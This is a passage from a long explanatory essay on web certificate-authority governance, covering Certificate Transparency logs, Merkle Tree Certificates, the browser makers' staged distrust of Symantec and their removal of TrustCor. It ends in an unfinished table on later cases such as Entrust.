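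A monitor that ignores a forged certificate is harder to catch, because it can claim that it never received the certificate. Treitz sketches a remedy in which the monitor gives the browser a signed receipt. If the site's owner later finds the forgery in use, the receipt proves that the monitor had received it. In the model, a guilty party can then be identified even if authorities, logs and monitors are all corrupt. Nobody has developed this into a practical proposal.

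The auditing guarantee covers only the connections that Chrome audits. Firefox and Safari don't audit, so most users still depend on the honesty of the log operators. Even so, CT makes an attack much harder to hide, because the attacker now needs corrupt logs at two different operators as well as a corrupt authority.

### Which logs count?

Browser policy sets the requirement for two operators. Chrome requires receipts from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and from three for a longer one, and at least two of the logs must have different operators. Firefox and Safari use the same numbers. Until April 2022, Chrome required one receipt from a log run by Google. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) announced the switch to two independent operators.

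*Characterizing the Root Landscape of Certificate Transparency Logs* (Korzhitskii and Carlsson, 2020) found that the system relied on five log operators. Treitz counts seven or eight, depending on the browser. With seven operators, at least six must be honest to rule out a hidden forgery, because an attacker can pick any two. Google also has outsized influence over which operators are used. A website sends its certificate before it knows which browser is connecting, so it needs receipts that Chrome will accept, and other browsers have little room to choose different logs. Google runs some of the logs on Chrome's list itself.

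Google supervises the logs much as root programs supervise certificate authorities, but with far more automation. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a program that tests whether each log is available at least 99% of the time, includes the certificates it promised to, and stays consistent. Chrome's engineers aim to respond to problems within 24 hours, and log operators publish incident reports. Valsorda reported that one log, overloaded for about 30 minutes in August, turned away most submissions but lost none of those it accepted.

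Chrome can drop a log without much harm to websites. A certificate stays valid if one of its receipts comes from a log Chrome still accepts, even if Chrome has retired the log that issued the other receipt. This makes a log operator far easier to punish than a certificate authority, whose removal forces every customer to get a new certificate.

Outdated copies of Chrome also leave a gap. After 70 days without an updated list of logs, Chrome stops requiring receipts, because it might otherwise reject certificates recorded in logs missing from its list.

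### New logs and new certificates

The IETF published a second version of CT in 2021, but no major browser has adopted it. Log operators have instead been moving to static-ct-api, a format that keeps the Merkle tree but serves it as plain files. Let's Encrypt made its old-format logs read-only on November 30, 2025, and scheduled their shutdown for February 28, 2026, as announced in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025).

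Chrome at first required at least one receipt from an old-format log, partly because monitors that couldn't read the new format would have missed some certificates. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping this requirement after many of the major monitors could read the new format, and Chrome's current policy no longer includes it. Site owners who depend on a monitor that still can't read it could now miss a false certificate even though it is in a public log.

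Merkle Tree Certificates, a bigger change, are meant to protect websites against quantum computers, which could one day forge today's signatures. Signatures that resist quantum computers are large. One of the smaller standard kinds takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for ECDSA. A typical secure connection carries five signatures and two public keys, and Let's Encrypt estimates that simply replacing them with quantum-resistant versions would take well over 10 kilobytes and make some connections fail.

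In the new scheme, the CA keeps its own log and signs the top hash for a whole batch of certificates at once. Browsers normally receive these signed hashes ahead of time, so the website needs to send only its public key, a proof of inclusion like the three hashes above, and one signature made with its own key. Logging is no longer a separate step, because a certificate outside the tree has no proof of inclusion and can't work.

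A CA could still show different trees to different people, so other organisations will have to cosign them. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* that Apple's root program will require three cosignatures and limit the certificates' lifetime to seven days. Chrome plans to allow up to 47 days but strongly encourages seven. Cloudflare, an internet company, has applied to four root programs, according to Zorz (2026) in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*. Let's Encrypt is also aiming for 2027.

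Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) also raises the possibility that continuous outside monitoring could replace the yearly audits. Another idea in the plan is for authorities to publish lasting proof that each applicant controlled the name, so that outsiders could check an authority's work without asking the site's owner. They would still miss an attacker who had taken over library.example for long enough to pass the check, because the proof would be genuine and only the library would know that it hadn't asked for the certificate.

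## How did browsers withdraw trust from Symantec, one of the largest authorities?

Browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days of learning about the forged certificates. They couldn't act that quickly with Symantec, a security company that owned some of the web's oldest certificate brands, including VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL. In January 2015, Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid website certificates. Google and Mozilla instead withdrew trust in stages over 2017 and 2018, and Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor during that time.

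### Test certificates for google.com

On September 14, 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand signed an extended validation (EV) precertificate for google.com without Google's knowledge. For EV certificates, the authority also checks the applicant's legal identity. Chrome already required authorities to log EV certificates, and Google found this one in the logs (Somogyi and Eijdenberg 2015, *Improved Digital Certificate Security*). The precertificate was valid for one day and came from an internal test at Symantec. Google blocked its key and had no reason to think anyone had used it against users.

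Symantec fired three employees and reported 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Google then found several more using only the logs "and a few minutes of work" (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec searched again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a list of the company's failures and its replies, dates the practice back to 2009. Some of Symantec's software testers had a tool that let them skip the usual review, and the staff responsible for checking applications didn't always check those from colleagues. Most of the certificates were for unregistered domain names, which the industry's rules had allowed until April 2014, so the direct danger was small. Google was more worried that Symantec still didn't know what it had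 signed after carrying out an audit.

Google ordered Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 1, 2016, or risk warnings in Chrome. At the time, other authorities had to log only Extended Validation (EV) certificates. Google also asked Symantec to explain the cause of each failure and undergo an outside security audit.

### An organisation called "test" in Korea

On January 19, 2017, Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, published a list of suspicious certificates he had found in the logs. Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla copied his message into a public bug report (Wilson, *Symantec*). Symantec had issued four of the certificates for example.com on July 14, 2016, six weeks after Google's logging order took effect. ICANN, which owns that name, told Ayer it hadn't authorised them. Two others each covered eleven names, such as test.com and test1.com, most of which belonged to unrelated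 owners. Many more named an organisation called "test" in "test, Korea", which Ayer doubted existed.

Symantec traced 127 certificates to CrossCert, a Korean partner that checked applicants and issued certificates on Symantec's behalf. According to the company's account in *Symantec Response T* (Medin, 2017), Symantec's software had flagged the certificates as suspect, but a partner's staff could override a flag, and CrossCert's managers had authorised their staff to do this for tests. Mozilla said Symantec had no process for reviewing the overrides.

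Three other partners, Certisign, Certsuperior and Certisur, had the same power to issue certificates. When Gervase Markham of Mozilla asked Symantec how it checked that its partners followed the rules, Symantec said it relied on their audits. Those audits had serious gaps. To save money, CrossCert had cut the list of intermediate certificates that its auditor would sample, and the auditor's report didn't mention this. Certisur had never had an audit against the Baseline Requirements, the industry's common rules. Certsuperior's audit found badly trained staff issuing certificates on an insecure network. Symantec made Certsuperior fix these problems within 90 days, but didn't check the certificates Certsuperior had issued in the meantime.

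Even a thorough audit might have missed the 127 certificates. CrossCert's latest audit covered the year ending in June 2016, and it had issued all of the certificates either before June 2012 or after June 2016.

Symantec had also given the bank UniCredit an intermediate certificate that could sign for any website. UniCredit repeatedly issued certificates that broke the rules, and never produced an adequate audit. Symantec eventually told it to stop, but revoked the intermediate only after UniCredit issued another certificate in October 2016. Earlier that year, Symantec had assured Mozilla that it had disclosed all its intermediates and their audits. It had left out UniCredit's, which it later called an oversight.

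### What the 127 and the 30,000 counted

In March 2017 Google announced that the number of misissued certificates had grown from 127 to at least 30,000. *Symantec deserves a certificate for shouting about Google* reprints Symantec's reply from the next day. Symantec called Google's claims "exaggerated and misleading", insisted that the number was 127, and said that these certificates had harmed no consumers. It also complained that Google had singled it out, even though Ayer's list included certificates from several authorities.

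Symantec and Google were counting different things. Symantec's 127 were the certificates from Ayer's list that CrossCert had issued for testing. Google's figure almost certainly covered every certificate still in use that relied on checks by any of the four partners. In *Questions for Symantec*, Symantec reported that in April there were 10,603 of these for CrossCert, 13,521 for Certisign, 4,430 for Certsuperior and 2,935 for Certisur, a total of 31,489.

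Google's wording suggested that most of the 31,489 certificates named the wrong party, which nobody had shown. But Symantec couldn't show that anyone had checked them properly. Browser makers have to decide whether to accept each certificate, so the number that lacked proof of proper checks was more useful to them than the number proven to name the wrong party.

The companies also disagreed about what to do with these certificates. At the time, the Baseline Requirements required an authority to revoke a certificate within 24 hours of learning that it had been issued against the rules. Symantec revoked the 31 test certificates that were still valid, but refused to revoke everything its partners had approved. Medin argued that revocation disrupts customers and should be kept for "clear security risks". Symantec would instead repeat CrossCert's checks from scratch and review the other partners'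 records. Mozilla pointed out that the partners had written those records themselves. Ryan Sleevi, the engineer who led Google's side of the dispute, asked whether Symantec thought it could ignore rules it disagreed with.

Symantec was right about the disruption, and browser makers later cited it to explain their own slow timetable. However, the rules didn't leave that decision to the certificate authority.

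### Google's first proposal

Sleevi published the proposal on March 23, 2017, and Markham (2017) reprints it in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*. Chrome would accept new Symantec certificates only if they were valid for nine months or less. For at least a year, it would also stop showing the organisation's name in the address bar for Symantec's EV certificates, which would have removed the main visible benefit of an expensive product.

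Chrome would set a maximum lifetime for existing Symantec certificates and lower it with almost every release. The limit would fall from 1,023 days in Chrome 59 to 837 in Chrome 60, 651 in Chrome 61 and eventually 279 in Chrome 64, due in January 2018. A two-year Symantec certificate for library.example would have worked in Chrome 60 and failed in Chrome 61. The library could then have bought a new one from Symantec or another authority.

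Sleevi gave several reasons for not cutting Symantec off at once. Users would see so many warnings that they would learn to ignore them. Website owners would have no time to compare other suppliers, and some needed Symantec because older devices recognised its roots. If only one browser acted, people would blame the browser for the errors. Firefox data suggested that Symantec accounted for 42% of certificate checks. Sleevi noted that this figure overstated the likely damage because it gave extra weight to busy sites and included many certificates that wouldn't be affected.

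In April Symantec made a counter-proposal based on more audits, including an audit of all active EV certificates and another of all certificates its partners had issued. It warned that some mobile apps, devices and critical infrastructure accepted only Symantec's certificates, and that switching them to other certificates could take years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Offers Collaborative Proposal to End Google Spat*.

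Google didn't think audits would settle the matter. In *Google's past discussions with Symantec*, Sleevi (2017) describes telling Symantec's leaders that an organisation can game an audit by limiting its scope, as CrossCert had done. Google cared more about how quickly and openly an authority dealt with its failures, and it cited two of Symantec's competitors, GoDaddy and DigiCert, as good examples.

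### Moving issuance to an outside operator

On April 18 Google suggested a different remedy to Symantec's chief executive and chief technology officer. Symantec could keep its customers and its brand while another authority took over the checking and signing. Google published the full proposal in May, and Markham (2017) copied it into *Google Plan for Symantec posted*.

Under this plan, the library would still order its certificate from Symantec, which could collect the documents and pass them to the outside operator. The operator would check that the library controlled its domain name and sign the certificate with a new intermediate's key, which it would keep on its own systems. Symantec's old root would sign the intermediate, so devices that trusted only Symantec's roots would still accept the library's certificate. Chrome would have a list of the new intermediates and reject any new certificate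 from Symantec that didn't chain through one of them.

Several conditions were meant to keep the operator independent:

- The operator could have no affiliation with Symantec and had to have run trusted roots for at least two years.
- Symantec could take no part in verifying applicants, and the operator couldn't hand the checking of domain names to anyone else.
- Any misissuance would count against both companies, as if it had happened in their own operations. A careless operator would therefore put its existing business at risk.
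- Audits would cover periods of at most 90 days in the first year and six months in the second, before returning to the usual yearly cycle.

A certificate could last as long as any other authority's if the operator redid every check, but at most 13 months if it reused Symantec's earlier checks during the transition. Extended validation (EV) certificates would keep their special treatment. Symantec could later build new systems of its own and apply to have new roots accepted.

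Kathleen Wilson wasn't convinced that Symantec needed an outside operator. Her most serious concerns were about Symantec's partners, so she thought it would be safer for Symantec to hire more staff and do the checking itself. Her plan would have dealt with the problems at CrossCert, one of those partners, but the outside operator also dealt with those at Symantec, whose own employees had issued the test certificates of 2015.

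### The argument over dates

Symantec welcomed the plan as less disruptive than the first one, but objected to the timetable. Its website security chief, Roxane Divol, told customers that it would cause "significant business disruption and additional expense", SearchSecurity reported. The company said it needed time to find a partner with enough capacity, write the software to connect their systems, and repeat the checks on a very large number of customers. In July, *Symantec Update on SubCA Proposal* (Medin, 2017) reported on the company's progress and asked for the outside operator to start on December 1 instead of August 8, and for the older certificates to keep working until May 1, 2018. Symantec also objected to Mozilla's demand for a date in 2018 when browsers would reject everything from Symantec's old systems.

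Google announced its final plan on July 27, 2017. The table shows how the terms changed.

| | March 2017 | May 2017 | July 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New certificates | Symantec issues them, for nine months at most | An outside operator issues them from August 8, 2017 | An outside operator issues them from December 1, 2017 |
| Existing certificates issued before June 1, 2016 | Chrome rejects those with lifetimes over nine months by early 2018 | Chrome rejects them all by January 18, 2018 | Chrome 66 rejects them all from April 17, 2018 |
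| Certificates issued later by Symantec's old systems | Same as above | Chrome accepts them if they are in the logs | Chrome 70 rejects them all from October 2018 |

Symantec had to start logging every certificate it issued publicly on June 1, 2016. Certificates from before that date were riskier because nobody outside the company could list them all, so browsers stopped trusting those first.

Symantec got the December start it wanted, and its older certificates lasted to within two weeks of the date it had requested. In return, it had to accept the complete rejection of its old systems. Google said it had skipped Chrome 62 because website owners needed more time, and Chrome 63 to 65 because many companies freeze system changes around the end of the year.

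Some contributors to Mozilla's public forum thought Google had given in. Alex Gaynor argued that a company worried about a December freeze could replace its certificates earlier, and that authorities shouldn't benefit from delaying the process. Eric Mill accused Symantec of "hardball tactics". Another contributor recalled that browsers had dropped DigiNotar abruptly without disaster. Jakob Bohm replied that DigiNotar had served a single country.

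Mozilla had wanted to reject the older certificates on December 1, 2017, but it accepted Google's later dates because it judged that consistency across browsers mattered more than acting a few months sooner. J.C. Jones had pointed out that Mozilla would otherwise spend over five months explaining why some sites worked in Chrome but not in Firefox. The delay left users exposed for longer to any bad certificates among the older ones. This risk was easier to accept than it would have been with DigiNotar, because nobody knew of an attack using the older Symantec certificates.

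### The sale and the exceptions

Symantec chose DigiCert as the outside operator, a temporary arrangement meant to let Symantec regain browsers' trust. But Symantec soon decided to leave the market and sell DigiCert its whole certificate business instead of building new systems. Markham had already warned that a change of ownership would be no reason to renegotiate the dates, so DigiCert couldn't delay the distrust of the old roots by buying them. DigiCert took over checking and issuing certificates on December 1, 2017, according to DigiCert (2017).

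Chrome 70 still accepted a small number of certificates under Symantec's roots. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) exempted those from intermediates that other organisations ran and had audited independently. By April 2017, only Apple and Google still ran such intermediates under Symantec's program for large customers. Google therefore benefited from its own exemption, but there was a sound reason for it. Symantec had signed these intermediates but didn't control their keys or decide what they issued, so its failures weren't a reason to distrust their certificates.

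Businesses could also set Chrome to keep accepting the old certificates on their own computers until January 1, 2019 (Google, *Distrust of the Symantec PKI*, 2018).

### The sites that didn't move

Website owners had months of warning. From October 2017, Chrome's developer tools displayed a message on affected sites. Each change then reached Chrome's test versions before the main release, so owners who tried their sites in a test version could see the failure before most visitors did. Chrome 66, for example, started rejecting the older certificates for its earliest testers in January 2018, for beta users in March and for everyone else in April.

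The browser makers also needed Symantec to contact its customers, which went less well. In July 2017, Symantec urged customers to replace their older certificates by August 8. Mill pointed out that this was only the proposed date for an outside operator to start issuing new certificates, and that no existing certificate was due to fail before August 31. He suspected Symantec of alarming its customers to gain leverage in the negotiations, but it is just as plausible that Symantec was confused.

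*Majority of Companies Prepared for Upcoming Chrome 70 Distrust* (Rowley, 2018) reported that, a little over a month before Chrome 70's release, 1–2% of the main domains in a list of the million most popular websites still had certificates that Chrome 70 would reject. In October, Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* put the share at "well over 1%", even though DigiCert was offering free replacements. SearchSecurity's *Mozilla delays distrust of Symantec TLS certificates, Google doesn't* (2018) counted about 13,000 sites.

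Mozilla postponed the final step from Firefox 63 to Firefox 64, acknowledging that this left users at additional risk. A year earlier, it had told Symantec that it would "look dimly" on last-minute requests to move the dates. Google kept to its schedule. Firefox users could reach the sites still using Symantec certificates for a few more weeks, but Chrome had far more users, so the sites' owners had little to gain from waiting to replace them.

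### Why such a large authority could be sanctioned

Symantec's customers could leave because other authorities also sold certificates. DigiCert or any other competitor could issue a certificate for library.example without needing any secrets from Symantec. This is also why an outside operator could take over issuing certificates for Symantec.

Switching was also easy. Websites kept their names and servers, and Symantec's customers got the new certificate for free. According to DigiCert's *Our Latest Symantec Distrust Guidance*, one replacement certificate satisfied Chrome, Firefox and Apple's software. Even so, thousands of sites waited until the last weeks to switch.

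Nearly fifteen months passed between the final plan and Chrome 70. In that time, many certificates would have expired and needed replacing anyway, and DigiCert had time to build up its capacity. DigiNotar's customers did not get comparable notice. Long notice is possible only when the relying party can tolerate some risk in the meantime. It also gives the issuer time to bargain, as Symantec did.

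Because the browsers coordinated, customers could not play one off against another. Google, Mozilla and Opera backed the plan in June 2017, according to TechTarget's *Symantec certificate authority aims for more delays on browser trust*. By September 2018, Apple had rejected some of the certificates and planned to reject the rest that autumn, according to Wordfence's *Reminder* (2018). If Chrome had acted alone, Symantec could have told customers that Chrome was broken. Once the other browsers also rejected the certificates, a website that kept its old one would lose visitors whichever browser they used.

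The most important of these conditions were the availability of other suppliers and the ease of switching to them. Without them, more notice would only have postponed the damage, and joint action by the browsers would have made it worse. Switching was harder for some older devices, which recognised Symantec's roots and couldn't easily get new ones. DigiCert could therefore still issue certificates for them from the old hierarchy under special agreements. Google told website owners to serve those certificates only to the old devices, not to browsers.

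## Why was TrustCor removed when no bad certificate had been found?

DigiNotar's servers and Symantec's staff had signed certificates that they shouldn't have. Nobody found such a certificate from TrustCor, a small certificate authority registered in Panama. Mozilla, Microsoft, Apple and Google stopped trusting it anyway between November 2022 and March 2023 because of doubts about the company itself.

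Most of TrustCor's website certificates went to customers of one service that gives home computers a fixed internet name. TrustCor also issued certificates for signing email and software, and ran an encrypted email service called MsgSafe. Rachel McPherson, who was in charge of its certificate business, called TrustCor an exemplary and fully audited authority in *False Claims and Media* (2022).

### The code in the email app

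Earlier in 2022, Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary and Serge Egelman of the University of California, Berkeley, had found that some Android apps were secretly collecting data about their users. The apps' developers had included a package of code from Measurement Systems, another Panamanian company. Google banned the package from its app store. The researchers then came across TrustCor while looking into who had registered the web addresses that the package used.

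Reardon (2022) described the connections in *concerns about Trustcor*, posted on Mozilla's public forum on November 8. TrustCor and Measurement Systems had registered in Panama a month apart, with the same officers. As far as Reardon knew, the officers were involved in only three companies, so they didn't seem to be agents who register companies in bulk. Another firm, Vostrom Holdings, had registered Measurement Systems' web address and also trustcor.co, which led to TrustCor's site. Vostrom did business as Packet Forensics, which sells equipment for lawful interception. A company that intercepts encrypted traffic would have an obvious use for an authority willing to sign false certificates, but Reardon didn't accuse TrustCor of this.

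The package was also in a test version of MsgSafe's Android app. The researchers had found only scrambled, hard-to-read copies in other apps, but MsgSafe's copy was readable. On November 20, Egelman reported that this copy contained the address of a MsgSafe server. Copies in other apps had a Measurement Systems address in the same place and sent users' data there. Somebody had evidently adapted the package for MsgSafe.

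MsgSafe advertised that it couldn't read its users' email, but Reardon found that the web version encrypted messages only in transit, so they reached MsgSafe's server in readable form. One of TrustCor's founders had also registered domain names, such as protonmails.com, that resembled those of competing services, and used them to send visitors to MsgSafe.

Reardon stressed that he had no evidence of a bad certificate. But he could check only the public logs, which cover website certificates, and he knew of no comparable record for email or software.

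Google and Apple staff added their own observations. No other publicly trusted authority used TrustCor's auditor. TrustCor's audit reports placed its operations in Toronto, but its data centres were in Phoenix, Arizona. The Canadian address it had given the root programs seemed to belong to a row of shops, and business records showed that it had ceased activity in Ontario in 2016. Google also studied TrustCor's website certificates and found no sign of misissuance.

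### TrustCor's answers

McPherson replied within hours that TrustCor certainly had no officers in common with the other companies, and suggested that someone might have set up American companies with similar names to harm TrustCor. Ten days later she said instead that TrustCor and Measurement Systems had shared a group of investors, and that TrustCor's employees had learned this only recently. According to her, the shared ownership had ended in mid-2021, when ownership passed to the employees, but a founder's death had delayed the paperwork. She also said that an "exclusion agreement" had always kept shareholders away from the certificate business.

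She said a contract developer had added the code without permission and set up the server that received the data. TrustCor had recovered a copy of the server from a backup and concluded that it probably just forwarded the data elsewhere. The developer had never had access to the certificate systems, which were on a separate network in a different data centre. Fewer than one in a thousand MsgSafe users could have downloaded the app, and TrustCor had abandoned the app more than three years earlier.

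Her other explanations were more ordinary. She said the audit reports listed Toronto because key staff worked in Canada, and that the auditor was on the approved list. According to her, the lookalike names had been cheap advertising in 2016, and visitors could see at once that they had arrived at MsgSafe.

Some of this was reasonable, since a dishonest app developer couldn't have signed certificates if the networks were as separate as McPherson described. But when Reardon asked in which countries TrustCor was a legal entity, McPherson named only Panama and declined on legal advice to explain the rest of its structure. She argued that the exclusion agreement made TrustCor's ownership irrelevant, and that no rule required an authority to disclose its whole chain of owners. Watson Ladd, a participant in the discussion, asked how TrustCor could have shared investors with Measurement Systems and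 still be sure that it had never shared an owner with a defence company, and he found the replies evasive.

### How Mozilla weighed the risk

On the day of Reardon's post, Mozilla (2022) gave TrustCor two weeks to answer a list of questions and announced the possible outcomes. If TrustCor could show the accusations were baseless, it would stay in the root store. If the concerns were justified but there was no sign of misuse, Mozilla would set a distrust-after date and remove the roots once the existing certificates had expired. Evidence of misuse or backdated certificates would lead to faster removal. Mozilla later gave itself an extra week, and on November 30 it chose the second outcome.

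Mozilla based its decision on facts that it said nobody had disputed. TrustCor and the spyware company had shared officers until at least 2021, and TrustCor's finance chief had also been an officer of the companies that owned both. McPherson ran both the certificate business and MsgSafe from day to day, which weakened the claim that they were separate. The contract developer had had access to the readable source code of both MsgSafe and the spyware. It remained unclear whether the same man had once been chief executive of both companies. Mozilla acknowledged that there was no evidence of misissuance, and its stated reasons didn't include the most alarming suspicion, which concerned Packet Forensics.

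Mozilla argued that certificate authorities hold a highly trusted position, and that it was unacceptable for one to have such close ties to a company that distributed malware. Mozilla keeps an authority only if the benefit to users outweighs the risk. TrustCor had based its case for its benefits largely on MsgSafe, but MsgSafe's app had contained the spyware and its encryption didn't work as advertised, so there was little benefit to weigh against the risk.

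The argument also depends on misuse being hard to observe, though Mozilla didn't say so. Outsiders couldn't see every email certificate TrustCor issued, and even a false website certificate in a public log works until someone notices it. If Mozilla had kept TrustCor and waited for the first false certificate, someone could have used it before anyone noticed, so Mozilla had to judge what TrustCor was likely to do.

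A root program should keep an authority if *B* > *p* × *L*, where *B* is the benefit to users, *p* the probability that the authority will misuse its power, and *L* the harm if it does. *L* is about the same for every authority, because each can sign for any website, but *B* is much larger for an authority with many customers. The highest acceptable *p* is *B*/*L*. If *B* grows in proportion to the number of websites served, that limit is 1,000 times as high for an authority with 1,000 times as many websites as TrustCor.

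Mozilla published no such numbers, but the formula helps explain why TrustCor was removed in about three weeks over its connections, while Symantec negotiated for months after issuing certificates that broke the rules.

### Was this guilt by association?

McPherson pointed out that TrustCor had passed its audits and that the public logs contained nothing against it. She argued that if browser makers ignored this, the safeguards were a waste of everyone's time and money. She also noted that governments and defence companies owned some of the other trusted authorities.

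In the discussion on Mozilla's forum (2022), someone who had worked with TrustCor in the CA/Browser Forum defended the company. This person wrote that a TrustCor representative had pushed for stricter network security rules and that the company had handled four earlier incidents well.

The comparison with government-owned authorities is the hardest part of the objection to answer. A government may have a stronger motive for spying than TrustCor's investors did, but when it runs an authority openly, a root program can take precautions. Mozilla, for example, accepts Kamu SM's certificates only for Turkish domain names. TrustCor's ties, by contrast, became known only because two researchers were investigating something else. This is a good reason to require every authority to disclose its owners, but a weaker reason to remove one that, by its own account, had broken no disclosure rule.

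The case against TrustCor rested on its own conduct as well as its investors. The spyware was in TrustCor's own product and sent data to a server with a MsgSafe address. Even if the developer acted alone, TrustCor's managers had failed to notice the code or the server for years. McPherson's first answer about the officers also turned out to be unreliable. It may have been an honest mistake, but that would mean the person running the authority hadn't known who its owners were in business with.

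TrustCor's clean record was weak evidence in its favour, because an authority being saved for a few secret attacks would also have a clean record until the first one.

### Four browser makers, four dates

| Browser maker | Cut-off for new certificates | What happened to older certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | November 1, 2022, according to TrustCor | The cut-off did not affect them |
| Mozilla | November 30, 2022 | Firefox accepted them until they expired |
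| Apple | December 1, 2022 | Apple's software accepted them until they expired |
| Google | Chrome 111, about March 7, 2023 | Chrome rejected them from the same date |

Chrome's date mattered most for websites. A site with a TrustCor certificate from October 2022 had to replace it by March 2023 to keep working in Chrome, though Firefox and Safari would have accepted it for most of that year. Google had announced the change on December 15, almost twelve weeks ahead. Chrome also blocklisted the three TrustCor roots, so backdating a certificate wouldn't have helped.

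Mozilla's distrust-after date was easier on customers but relied on TrustCor to date its certificates honestly. To keep TrustCor from regaining trust through another authority, Mozilla also barred the other authorities in its store from cross-signing TrustCor's roots. TrustCor could issue certificates under another authority only if that authority did all the checking and signing on its own systems, much as Google had proposed for Symantec.

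Microsoft's cut-off is the hardest to defend. Mozilla, Google and Apple questioned TrustCor in public in November, but Microsoft asked nothing in the first two and a half weeks of the discussion. After Mozilla's decision, McPherson complained that Microsoft had given no advance notice. The cut-off date also fell a week before Reardon's post, so customers who bought certificates during that week could not have known that anything was wrong. By McPherson's count, more than 1,200 customers had obtained certificates in November that Microsoft's software then rejected.

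The browser makers' reasons differed as well. Mozilla cited the ties to a malware company and the balance of risk and benefit. Google cited a "loss of confidence" in TrustCor's ability to protect Chrome's users. Apple's *Information about distrusting TrustCor Systems Certification Authorities* mentions only "issues related to its audits".

### Could a public regulator act on a loss of confidence?

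Google said the discussion hadn't shown why continued trust in TrustCor was justified. TrustCor therefore had to show that it deserved to stay on the list of trusted certificate authorities, and nobody had to prove that it had done anything wrong. Browser makers can require this because their rules give no authority a right to be on the list.

Before a public regulator takes something valuable away from a company, it must generally tell the company its concerns, hear its answer and give reasons that the evidence supports. The company can also challenge the decision in court. Mozilla did much of this voluntarily. It gave TrustCor written questions, time to reply and a decision with references, but there was no independent judge and no ownership rule that TrustCor could have read beforehand. A regulator that copied Microsoft's cut-off would probably have trouble explaining to a court why it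 had penalised customers for purchases made before the first accusation.

Due process doesn't always require proof of past misuse, though. In 2021, the US Federal Communications Commission revoked the permission of China Telecom's American subsidiary to provide telephone services in the United States. Its main reason was that the Chinese government could use its control over the company for spying or disruption. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2022. The commission didn't have to prove that the company had spied on anyone, but it had stronger grounds than Mozilla did. Government security agencies had recommended the revocation, and the commission found that the company had been untruthful and had broken a security agreement. The Dutch regulator OPTA had even stronger grounds against DigiNotar, because investigators had already confirmed the break-in.

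A regulator could therefore act on a loss of confidence if the law allows it to judge future risk and it can document the facts behind its judgement. Suspicion alone, which questions about Nvidia's ties to some of its customers might raise, would be a weak basis for action. The regulator would have a stronger case if it set conditions before relying on a chipmaker's keys. It could require the chipmaker to disclose its owners and close business partners, and to answer questions fully within a fixed time. A false or incomplete answer would then be a breach that the regulator could prove. Under such a rule, McPherson's refusal to explain TrustCor's structure would have been enough to justify removing TrustCor.

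Mozilla's weighing of risk against benefit would be harder to adopt. Few people would have missed TrustCor, so modest doubts were enough to justify removing it. Under the same test, a regulator would have to tolerate much more serious doubts about a chipmaker whose products fill most AI data centres.

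## What gave browsers power over certificate authorities, and where did it end?

Browser makers can sanction a certificate authority only by changing their own software, but that was enough to remove TrustCor in three weeks and push Symantec out of the certificate business.

### What makes the threat credible

The threat of removal works under four conditions. Removal must badly hurt the authority's business, which it does because few websites will pay for a certificate that Chrome rejects. It must do little harm to the browser maker. The authority's customers must be able to switch to another authority. Outsiders must also be able to see misconduct, which on the web they do mostly through public logs and incident reports.

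The threat deters an authority if

*d* × *r* × *V* > *G*

where *G* is what the authority gains by breaking the rules, *V* is what it would lose through removal, *d* is the chance that someone detects the breach, and *r* is the chance that browser makers then act. Suppose that skipping some checks would save an authority $1 million and that removal would cost it $20 million. The threat works if *d* × *r* is above 5%.

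*r* depends on the test from the TrustCor case, which weighs an authority's benefit to users against the harm that browser makers expect from keeping it. Most of that benefit is that its customers' websites keep working. When those websites can get a replacement certificate cheaply, the benefit shrinks and *V* stays as high. If they couldn't get one at all, *r* would be close to zero, however much the authority stood to lose.

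*V* varies between authorities, and removal does not always ruin them. DigiNotar went bankrupt, but DigiCert paid Symantec about $950 million, plus a stake in DigiCert, for the business that browsers were about to distrust. Chunghwa Telecom, which Chrome acted against in 2025, is mainly a phone company.

*New Directions for Trust in the Certificate Authority Ecosystem* (2018) explains why users and website owners don't have the power that browser makers have. Paying a supplier gives a customer power over it only if the customer can withhold the money, is paying the party it has to trust, and has an alternative. People who browse the web depend on certificate authorities but pay them nothing. The library in the earlier examples pays one authority but depends on the honesty of all of them. Browser makers don't pay authorities either, but they control whether an authority's certificates work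 in their browsers.

### Monopoly plus discretion minus accountability

The 2018 study also uses economist Robert Klitgaard's formula for corruption, which is monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. It calls the result "tension" because it doesn't allege corruption by any authority. On monopoly, it found that Let's Encrypt had issued more than half of all valid website certificates in June 2017. Discretion was high because an authority needs nobody's approval to issue a certificate.

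To judge accountability, the study examined the version history of NSS, the software library that contains Mozilla's root store. Mozilla delisted or distrusted 13 certificates between 2008 and mid-2017. Over roughly the same period, the study counted 193 occasions when an authority issued certificates without authorisation and 1,614 when one issued them for unregistered domains. None of the authorities that Mozilla delisted or distrusted after an incident was among the ten largest, so the study concluded that the largest authorities were hard to hold to account.

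The formula is useful as a checklist, but its three terms have no units, so nobody can add them. Market share is also a poor measure of monopoly here, because Let's Encrypt gives its certificates away and a site that wanted to leave could switch to any of dozens of other authorities.

The claim about the ten largest doesn't fit the study's own figures. StartCom, which belonged to the Chinese authority WoSign, ranked seventh among parent companies in one dataset and eighth in another, but Mozilla had stopped accepting new certificates from both companies in October 2016. The study may have missed this because Mozilla put the cut-off in Firefox's code and not in NSS. Still, StartCom had only about 1% of the market. The leader had more than half and the tenth-largest about 0.2%, so a place in the top ten didn't make an authority hard to remove.

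The study was right about the very largest. Its count ended just before browser makers settled their plan for Symantec, after months of negotiation.

### Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock

TrustCor wasn't the last authority to lose its place without a known break-in or forged certificate.

| Authority | Announcement | Chrome's cut-off for new certificates | Google's grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
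| Entrust | June 27, 2024 | November 11, 2024 | Six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve |
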